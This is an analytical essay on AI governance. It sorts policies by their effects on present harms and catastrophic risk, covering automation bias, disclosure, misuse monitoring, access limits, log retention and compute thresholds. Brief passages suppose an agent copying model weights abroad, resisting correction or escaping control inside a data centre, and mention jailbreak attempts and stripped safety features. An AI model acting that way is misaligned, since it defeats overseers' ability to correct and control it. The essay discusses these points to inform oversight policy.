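When a program recommends whether to grant someone a welfare benefit, oversight helps the claimant if an official reads the case, notices that the recommendation is wrong, feels free to reject it and does so. Civil society groups named this sort of automated decision among AI's existing effects in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*.

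Psychological research gives good reason to doubt the second and third steps. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better on the monitoring task. Those who had it missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. Results from a flight simulation may not apply to government offices, but a later study of government policies reached a similar conclusion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from the available evidence that people are unable to do what the policies ask. The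 policies can also make a faulty algorithm look legitimate.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the program wrongly refuses 200 claims a year, and officials who review every refusal catch a quarter of the errors. Then 50 people get their money and 150 don't, which is better than if the program ran alone. But suppose also that the agency would not have bought the program without the promise of oversight, and that its officials would have wrongly refused 120 claims by themselves. Then automation with oversight leaves 30 more people without money they are owed than if the agency had never bought the program.

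The EU's final AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system's output. But an official who knows about this tendency will probably still accept the system's output if they have four minutes per case and no access to the underlying records.

Overseeing a highly capable agent that works overnight on a company's network is different from reviewing one recommendation about one person. The overseer has to decide which of thousands of actions to look at, understand what those actions add up to, and stop the agent before it does something irreversible, such as copying a model's weights to a server abroad. In Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warns that agents which run for long periods, hold login credentials, use the internet and interact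 with one another reduce human oversight.

A sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goals might also try to prevent people from correcting it, which a benefits program doesn't do. In the Asterisk essay, everyone involved thinks that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centers or nuclear weapons. They disagree about controls outside the model, which some think will help manage AI's effects and others expect to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

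Oversight of benefits decisions and oversight of AI agents are two different measures. Good oversight of benefits decisions needs time, case records, protection for officials who disagree with the computer, and a working appeals process. Good oversight of an agent needs detailed logs, limits on what the agent can reach, alarms, and a shutdown mechanism that it can't disable. A government could require everything on either list without requiring anything on the other. The Center for AI Safety supports its entry with a passage from the EU's draft about the "possibility" for a human to intercede, which is vague enough to cover both. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is more demanding. It says people need the *capacity* as well as the authority to override AI systems, and it separately calls for an off-switch.

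The two measures do share the problem of deference, since people find it hard to second-guess an agent that has been right 500 times in a row. Research on keeping people alert might help in both settings, which is a reason to fund it but not to treat the two rules as one.

### Shared labels, different designs

The remaining entries from Arnold and Toner's list recur often, partly because their names are broad:

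- *Third-party audits:* Arnold and Toner suggest certifying the AI that federal agencies buy and creating a public body to supervise auditors. An auditor might compare a hiring tool's decisions across racial groups, or examine a frontier model during training for dangerous abilities, and someone qualified for the first job may be useless at the second. The 24 US experts consulted by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, put mandatory audits among the least promising ways to prevent catastrophes.
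- *Incident tracking:* Arnold and Toner want a public system with government money and investigatory powers, covering AI harms in general. Casper and colleagues propose reporting by frontier developers, which would miss a wrongful arrest caused by an ordinary facial recognition product.
- *Disclosure:* a rejected job applicant needs to know why the software rejected them, and a national security official needs a frontier model's test results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for transparency laws as the first step against loss of control, but Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei's own forecast of powerful AI within a year or two leaves little time for a second step.
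- *Liability:* in recommendations to the US Senate, the Future of Life Institute (2024) would apply the strictest liability to general-purpose systems above a threshold of capability, and leave specialized AI to the existing law of its field. A biased lending program might therefore face no new liability at all.

Scrutiny through the product cycle is the least precise of these labels. The Center for AI Safety supports it partly because sourcing training data responsibly would, as a side effect, slow the development of more capable AI. If companies could license data cheaply, creators would still get paid but the slowdown would disappear. Licensing AI systems is another form of scrutiny. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) endorsed a tiered system for general-purpose AI and high-risk specialized uses, with the strictest rules for the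 most capable models. The Center for AI Safety had quoted a brief from AI Now in favor of scrutiny, but AI Now's Sarah Myers West told The Verge that licensing might become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that lets companies carry on as before.

### Which entries have a mechanism on both sides?

Measurement science has the strongest claim to serve both agendas, because a single fix to a bad test can help reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks. Public-sector expertise comes next, though its effects depend on its remit and legal powers, which the lists mostly don't specify. Incident tracking could also serve both agendas if it covers AI systems broadly, not just frontier models.

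Liability can reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks through the same mechanism, since companies take more care when they expect to pay for damage. This incentive weakens as the damage grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Once a company expects a disaster to bankrupt it, it has no further financial reason to care how large the disaster is. Liability that applies only to the most capable models leaves many present harms unaddressed.

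Audits and disclosure serve both agendas only if the rules specify what each agenda needs someone to test or reveal. Otherwise the two sides have agreed to the measures without settling what they are for. Human oversight and product-cycle scrutiny, as the lists describe them, each cover measures that have little in common across the two agendas except the name. For example, a legislator who wants officials to correct benefits decisions and engineers to be able to stop a runaway agent will need a separate provision for each.

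## Which measures help one agenda and hurt the other, or leave it untouched?

A measure that helps one agenda can hurt the other in at least four ways. A disclosure rule can inform attackers as well as critics, and a search for dangerous users can intrude on everyone else's privacy. Limits on access can favour a few large companies. A privacy rule can keep safety staff from getting the records they need.

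Some of these conflicts are *built in*, because the same feature produces both the benefit and the harm, while others are *avoidable*, because another version of the measure would keep most of the benefit without the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule making developers publish every test result scores 5 for reducing present harms and −3 for reducing catastrophic risks, compared with no rule. A rule making them publish summaries and send the details to a regulator scores 4 and 1. The conflict is therefore avoidable, although the second rule prevents one unit less of present harm.

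### Information that helps critics and attackers

Details that help critics hold a developer to account can also show attackers how to misuse its model, as with published incident reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

Some of the best evidence comes from ordinary software, because companies publicly record flaws in their products. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting such flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that could not use the model. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms.

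The number of flaws that attackers exploited stayed about the same, even though each additional disclosure tells attackers where to look and many users are slow to install fixes. The share exploited within a month of disclosure, which was 1.4% before the launch, fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in "zero-days", flaws that attackers are already using when a company discloses them. This suggests that the firms were finding flaws before attackers did.

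The result is encouraging for disclosure, but it covers only flaws that companies could repair. Developers may have no similar fix for a trick that gets past an AI model's safeguards, and they can't update copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip. The conflict is inherent in open-weight models, because the same download lets critics study the model freely and lets attackers alter it.

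Written disclosures can largely avoid the conflict, because critics and attackers mostly want different details. A table of a hiring tool's error rates by race can help someone investigate discrimination but wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing a system's design, the methods used to test it and its general hazards, but sharing the exact prompts that defeat its safeguards only through trusted channels. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already demonstrated those risks.

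*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests making some disclosures to an oversight body instead of the public, which can also stop people from gaming automated decisions. Job applicants, for example, could tailor their answers if they knew exactly how software scored them.

The drawback of tiered disclosure is that the public has to trust whoever sees the details. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and METR published a review (METR, 2026). Readers of the review could learn what METR thought of the evidence but couldn't check the redacted parts themselves.

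A company may also withhold information about a risk from the regulator because it fears a lawsuit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, therefore recommends legal protection for those who disclose risks. But protection that is too broad will weaken liability, one of the measures most often listed as common ground.

Secrecy also carries risks. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) testified to the US Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the National Security Agency had kept some software flaws open for surveillance, and that criminals and hostile states then found and used them.

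### Watching everyone to catch a few

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account for misuse connected with violence, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, but it had not told the police. The company had concluded that the activity did not meet its standard for a referral, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". After the Canadian government summoned its executives, OpenAI said it would improve its referral practices, Global News reports.

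The eight deaths in this case are a terrible present harm, but far smaller than a society-wide catastrophe. The case still bears on catastrophic risk, because a company looking for someone planning a biological attack would monitor conversations and refer suspects in much the same way. Michael Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) argues against making police reports the main response.

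The standard for referring users to the police matters because even an accurate monitoring system can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious violence. A system that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users will flag 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. If the company reports every flag, the police will receive the names and private chats of more than 1,000 innocent people for each planner. A stricter standard protects more innocent people but leaves more planners unreported.

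Identity checks raise a similar problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers vet people who want access to capabilities with both harmful and beneficial uses, much as banks must verify customers to prevent money laundering. Anthropic announced that from July 2026 it might ask some users for a scan of a passport or driver's license, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the checks apply to a small group whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and give them a way to appeal. An innocent user may prefer a check to losing the account, but it creates a risk that their facial data will leak, and they can't replace that data.

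A company can't detect misuse without examining what people do, so some intrusion is unavoidable. But how many people are affected, and how much anyone learns about them, depends on the design. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a system for cloud providers that would keep and inspect logs only when a highly precise filter detects signs of certain kinds of misuse. This would spare most customers, but a filter strict enough to raise few false alarms would probably also miss some attackers.

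Governments could also limit identity checks to direct buyers of very large amounts of cloud computing, where the danger is greatest. Sastry and colleagues argue that this would place almost no privacy burden on consumers. Such a rule might help reveal who is training a powerful model, but because it protects ordinary users' privacy by exempting them, it would not help catch someone planning violence with a chatbot account.

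### Access limits that favour a few companies

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But the restriction gave some of the world's most powerful companies a head start in securing their products. All twelve launch partners were headquartered in the United States. Outside security researchers, who earn money by finding flaws in other companies' software, received no access. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that no African organisation received access either.

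In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Madhavi Singh warns that the project might violate US antitrust law. Google could secure its browser before its rivals secured theirs, and the project included the security company CrowdStrike but not its smaller competitors. Members would also share technical information and best practices, which might help them act together against nonmembers.

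Whether the excluded companies became less secure is less clear. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and found that those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, though some of that decline may continue an earlier trend. They reported about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China. Some companies without the model may therefore have received more help from human researchers, even as they fell further behind the Glasswing firms.

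The disadvantage could grow later. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* reports that the developers of such models expected equivalents to spread within six to twelve months, and argues that attackers would benefit before poorly funded defenders did. A hospital without early access would then face better-equipped attackers while its old flaws remained unfixed.

How to classify the project therefore depends on the alternative. Early access probably reduced present harms compared with giving the model to nobody, because the firms fixed flaws in widely used software. But the narrow release may have left many people exposed to theft and fraud compared with giving the model to a much wider group of trusted defenders. The project would then be a conflicting measure if wider access also carried a greater risk of a catastrophic attack.

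Any limit on access excludes someone, so some conflict is unavoidable, but the amount can vary. In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI had a broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts with a "small closed circle". OpenAI described expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

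OpenAI verifies the identity of these defenders, so its programme widens access partly by collecting more personal information. More accounts also give attackers more to steal. The US order of June 2026 against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models led to a shutdown for every customer, which SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality. A narrower shutdown would have required some way to establish each user's nationality.

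Singh proposes that companies in such a project ask the US Department of Justice to review it in advance. The department could examine how long the exclusive access would last, what members might share, and whether they were using the model to improve their commercial products. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it expedited its reviews of joint efforts to supply medicines and protective equipment. A review could limit the damage to competition, but even a quick one would delay fixes for some flaws.

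Licensing can also favour large companies because its cost takes up a smaller share of their revenue. If a licence to develop AI costs $5 million in legal work and testing, a company with $10 billion in revenue will spend 0.05% of it on the licence, and one with $10 million will spend half. A government could exempt small companies, but then one of them could build a dangerous model without a licence. The government could instead pay for their tests, which would keep them under the licensing rules at public expense.

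### Privacy rules that limit safety records

A measure against present harms can also get in the way of preventing catastrophes. Under the data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs for its purpose. This reduces the harm from leaks and surveillance, but it can conflict with keeping a complete log of requests to an AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a log creates a new store of personal data, which a court might later order the company to produce. Removing names may not be enough, because attackers in research cited by *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise.

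But a developer that keeps no logs may miss an attack spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each version might look like an isolated odd request, and only a system that can compare them will recognise the attack. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports another example from OpenAI, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another.

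In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. This mainly affected organisations that had used its models under an agreement that Anthropic would keep nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found retention difficult. Banks and law firms, for example, had their own rules about who may see confidential records.

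The pressure therefore came from customers and the rules they work under. The episode shows how a rule that protects confidential information can make a dangerous pattern harder to detect. The GDPR doesn't necessarily forbid such logs, and a company that can justify keeping them for 30 days might well comply.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to design systems that avoid this conflict. Under Anthropic's new system, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated software examines a rolling window of activity and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so no one at Anthropic has to read the content. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed OpenAI's version in August. In that version, OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation that triggered it.

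These systems should make most of the conflict avoidable if they work, but they have costs:

- *Money:* Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but customers who store the logs themselves have to pay their cloud provider.
- *Judgment:* the developer's staff can't read a flagged conversation to tell research from an attack unless the customer shares it. This is a serious weakness if the customer is the attacker.
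- *Coverage:* OpenAI designed its system for eligible business customers and developers, so it doesn't give people on ordinary consumer plans the same protection.

Neither company's announcement includes figures on how much misuse its system would miss. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated in November 2026, lets eligible customers use its most capable generally available models with no retention until the new system is ready. Anthropic had called retention essential to detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests, so by its own reasoning it has accepted weaker detection for these customers in the meantime. Its other safeguards still check each request as it arrives.

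### Compute thresholds and other independent measures

Some measures avoid these conflicts because they barely affect the other agenda. A compute threshold, for example, applies a rule only to AI models whose training took more than a set number of computing operations. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated in early 2024 that buying that much computing from a cloud provider would cost at least $100 million, far more than a university laboratory or a start-up could afford.

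Software that ranks job applicants or flags welfare claims for investigation can run on a tiny fraction of that, so the threshold won't cover it, however badly it discriminates. Even if a company builds its hiring tool on a frontier model, a report on whether that model can help make weapons won't show whether the tool treats applicants fairly. The threshold therefore scores (0, +), assuming the reports lead someone to prevent a disaster.

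The high threshold also protects privacy. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 computer chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so officials could monitor those chips without monitoring personal laptops. This helps explain why the present-harms score is close to zero rather than negative.

However, a high threshold misses some small models that could be dangerous. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The executive order therefore set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general one.

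Improvements in training methods make the problem worse. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a very uncertain estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 7 × 10²³ in five years.

If governments lowered the general threshold to keep up, they would have to monitor universities and small companies, and eventually perhaps individuals. The rule could then become a conflicting measure, because it would reduce catastrophic risk by increasing surveillance. It still wouldn't be a good way to find biased software, since the amount of computing used in training is a poor indicator of whether a system discriminates. A lower threshold for biological models alone would affect far fewer people but miss other dangerous models.

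Laws against intimate deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, help victims but have almost no effect on catastrophic risk. Rules that apply only above a compute threshold can't replace these laws, because some image generators are small enough to run on a phone.

Screening DNA orders mainly serves the catastrophic-risk agenda. DNA manufacturers check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen, which might stop an attacker even if a small, unregulated model supplied the design. Screening does not help with present harms such as a bank's software unfairly refusing someone a loan.

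### Is a limit on police face recognition really independent?

A city that prohibits its police from using face recognition to identify suspects could prevent wrongful arrests. The ban might also indirectly reduce catastrophic risk, because a government that could watch everyone might be able to suppress opposition indefinitely.

Guariglia's testimony partly supports this concern. Following one person used to take a lot of work, which limited how many people a government could watch. AI removes much of that limit. The Chinese government already combines face recognition with cameras and social media monitoring to find dissidents. A ban on face recognition would remove one part of such a system.

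A city's ban on face recognition probably wouldn't remove enough to make much difference. In another of Guariglia's examples, an AI model infers that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to its website, their social media activity and their phone's location, without needing to recognise a face. A city's ban also doesn't bind national intelligence agencies, which are better placed to build a nationwide system.

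The ban might also slightly increase catastrophic risk if it kept police from identifying someone preparing a major attack, though they would still have witnesses, phone records and other evidence. Unless there is evidence that either indirect effect is large, (+, 0) is a reasonable score, and the ban is independent.

A broader law might belong to a different class. Guariglia wants Congress to stop the government from buying personal data in bulk when it would otherwise need a warrant. This would restrict far more of the information that mass surveillance depends on, nationally as well as locally. It could reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks if it made it harder for a government to entrench its power, or reduce present harms at the expense of catastrophic risk if it also kept investigators from discovering a plot in time.

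## Does a measure keep its class when assumptions about AI change?

Suppose a government forbids developers to publish the weights of their most capable models and requires them to get a licence before selling access to one. This access rule could change class even if its wording stayed the same, because its effects depend on how fast AI improves and how an AI catastrophe would come about. The scores in this section compare the rule with having neither limit.

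### Why limits on access might weaken defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise work around them. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

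Narayanan and Kapoor call limits on access "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear weapons policy, and think such limits would mostly backfire. Many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever more intrusive measures to keep such models scarce. With fewer suppliers, more products would depend on the same model and one flaw could expose them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only staff at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. And a country that had relied on the limits would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model.

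They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to deal with harm. For example, controls on dangerous materials and laboratory equipment can stop a bioterrorist whether or not an AI model helped with the plan.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this conclusion depends on their forecast. If AI became a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, limits on access might help contain it. By contrast, promoting open models should make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but it might release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

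*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) returns to the question. It concedes that limits might help in the short run, but argues that they would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. As a precedent, it cites automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone could download them, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. The wider history of internet security is less reassuring, since for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

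Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. This weakens their case against the access rule. If a hospital will realistically keep running old software because it has no money to fix it, even a few months' delay has some value.

In a November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take its power to transform society and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow that change. AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves high on both axes. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they look for protection beyond nonproliferation and call resilience the most neglected defence.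 Someone can therefore expect very fast progress and still doubt the access rule, because they don't think limits on access will hold.

### Why resilience might be too slow

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the opposing forecast the "superintelligence perspective". On this view, AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, soon produce systems far more capable than any person, and transform the world shortly afterwards. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years and disputes their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

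In *The Problem*, which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that human-level AI would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. They cite Go, where within a year AI went from never having beaten a professional in a match to never losing a match to the best. They think the pace of AI progress has already caught governments unprepared. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a counterexample. These took over two decades to improve through repeated practice, which a game-playing system could do in hours. Mistakes on real roads can hurt people, which limits how fast developers can experiment.

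Both comparisons are fair, but some attacks are more like Go than driving. A hacker can try thousands of methods on a private copy of a program without hurting anyone or alerting its owner. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. At a hospital, someone has to approve, test and install a fix, so defenders may face more of the delays that make slow diffusion plausible.

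How much a delay helps depends on how long defenders need. Suppose the access rule keeps a dangerous capability from attackers for six months. If hospitals can fix the relevant flaws in four months, the rule prevents any exposure. If they need 36 months, it cuts their exposure from 36 months to 30. Both results require hospitals to start work at once, which is unlikely if nobody pays them to.

But a forecast of fast AI progress doesn't always favour the access rule. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason: AI is so unusual that defenders can't safely slow down while their adversaries speed up. The rule also governs only who may use a finished model, so it wouldn't stop a system from escaping control inside the developer's data centre before release. Preventing that would require limits on building the system.

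The table gives rough judgments of the access rule under three forecasts.

| Forecast | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes society over decades | −: fewer suppliers, less outside scrutiny | −: society relies on limits that eventually fail | None of the three, and worse on both counts |
| AI improves fast, with open models months behind | −: same reasons | + if defenders use the delay, 0 if they don't | Conflicting, or independent but harmful |
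| Superintelligence comes soon, and the limits hold | −: same reasons | +: fewer people can misuse it or lose control of it | Conflicting |

The first minus in each row is also disputable. If the rule kept useful tools away from enough fraudsters, it might reduce present harms overall, which would make the third row synergistic.

Other measures are less sensitive to forecasts. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Such a law will help victims of intimate deepfakes whether superintelligence arrives in three years or never.

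### Sudden and accumulated catastrophe

Such laws usually count as independent because they seem to have no bearing on catastrophe. That depends on how catastrophes happen. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can never recover:

- *Decisive:* an abrupt, large-scale event does the damage, usually because of a superintelligence. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills the people who might switch it off and turns the world's resources into paperclips.
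- *Accumulative:* smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society until a triggering event causes a collapse that can't be reversed.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040, in which each problem makes the next one harder to contain. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer believe official information start rioting, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

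The idea dates back to at least 2002, when Nick Bostrom warned that near-term choices might commit humanity to a slow loss of its core values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which also examines how incremental AI development could lead to catastrophe, quotes his warning.

If Kasirzadeh is right, some measures move from independent to synergistic. A ban on police face recognition scored (+, 0) on the assumption that one city's cameras have little effect on catastrophic risk. If surveillance weakens the trust a country needs in an emergency, a wider ban could score (+, +). Laws against deepfakes might change class for the same reason.

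The access rule could move the other way. It might push society toward Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which a handful of companies control the most capable AI and inequality reaches historic levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule prevents 6 units of decisive risk. If it also adds 2 units of accumulative risk, its score for catastrophic risk is +4, but if it adds 8 units, the score is −2.

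Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear nonproliferation, and a network of sector regulators to track accumulative risks. Kasirzadeh intends the two to complement each other. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about concentration, the central controls could add to the problems the regulators track.

### How strong is the link?

Kasirzadeh acknowledges in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications, and chose the harms in the scenario for their potential to affect whole systems. So the scenario can't show that ordinary harms usually contribute to catastrophe.

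Another objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that their damage is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states that a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think accumulated harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

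This objection matters less for sorting policies than for Kasirzadeh's thesis. The catastrophic-risk agenda covers disasters on the scale of a society, including a collapse lasting two centuries. A measure that made such a collapse less likely would be synergistic even if humanity would eventually have recovered.

The size of each harm's contribution is a bigger problem. Suppose the chance of an accumulated collapse is 1%, biased hiring software accounts for a twentieth of it, and a new law removes a tenth of the bias. If the effects are proportional, the law lowers the chance from 1% to 0.995%. That reduction may be too small to count, and the estimate of a twentieth is probably too high. The scenario's trigger is an attack on power grids, so securing the grids might prevent far more of the risk than any rule about hiring.

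Researchers can't easily measure these contributions. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety assessments neglect harms that develop through repeated use of AI, but they do not assume that these harms are as severe as existential threats. They point out that if someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, their chatbot use may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Averages can also hide severe harm to one group. Li and colleagues rightly insist that failing to detect a harm easily isn't evidence that it doesn't exist.

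An analyst should therefore write (+, ?) for a present-harms measure whose link to catastrophe is plausible but unmeasured, and change the question mark to a plus only after tracing a specific path from the harm to catastrophe. Disinformation and mass surveillance have fairly clear paths, but it's hard to see one for a wrongly refused welfare claim. A measure can be worthwhile without such a path. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the view that AI is dangerous mainly in combination with human failings, which would make serious harm more likely than existential harm. Someone who holds that view can support a measure solely because it reduces present harms.

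### Choosing a policy without agreeing on a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor reject giving each rival forecast about AI a probability and choosing the policy with the best expected result. They argue that there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so experts' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. They also think a compromise between the two sides is unlikely to work when a measure that helps under one forecast does damage under the other.

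They propose looking for policies that people with different values can accept and that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their "no regret" policies include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring reports of adverse events and protecting whistleblowers.

The access rule fails this test because it does harm if AI is a normal technology. But so does promoting competition through open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend even though they say it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue this policy cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course is difficult once people have downloaded a model.

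Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures blog, uses scenarios to test policies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The method is to trace what a policy would do in each of four possible futures:

- *Plan A:* the US, China and others agree to slow AI development and verify that everyone complies.
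- *Plan B:* without a strong agreement, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on making AI safe.
- *Plan C:* companies lead the race with little government involvement, and those in front have some concern for safety.
- *Plan D:* companies race, and the one in front isn't concerned about safety.

Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest and Plans C and D the most likely. Two priorities remain worthwhile under all four plans. The first is to improve the government's understanding of AI, partly through a joint congressional committee that could summon company leaders. The second is to prepare for an agreement with China. That would include a register of AI chips and a way to refit data centres so they can run approved models but not train new ones.

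Several popular proposals do worse. Export controls on chips, which limit access to AI by country, could deny China computing power in a short race. But they also encourage smuggling, which would make a later agreement harder to verify, and give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Tighter security at data centres would make models harder to steal, but might also let a company or government make dangerous progress in secret. Marsh can't tell whether either does more good than harm, so even someone who expects AGI soon may be unsure about limits on access.

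However, all four plans are routes to AGI, and none covers a world in which AI remains a normal technology for decades. A policy that passes this test might still fail Narayanan and Kapoor's. The post also barely covers present harms, so its results apply mainly to the second number in each pair.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend building the capacity to regulate before deciding how much to regulate. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that how to govern it is very uncertain, and that any new institution will take a long time to become competent. Leaving everything to the market would neglect risks that companies don't pay for, and strict precautionary rules might stifle useful products. They therefore recommend that governments start with reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, ways to share information with allies,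 and legal definitions that officials can update quickly.

Winter and Bullock say these steps would impose negligible burdens on companies and mainly cost taxpayers money. That is plausible for most of the steps, but one is building capacity for mandatory testing before release, and such testing could be expensive for developers if a government required it. Optimists and pessimists can agree to build this capacity while still disagreeing about what to do with it, so their agreement may be as brittle as the agreements Stix and Maas describe. The capacity is also of little use if officials wait too long to act.

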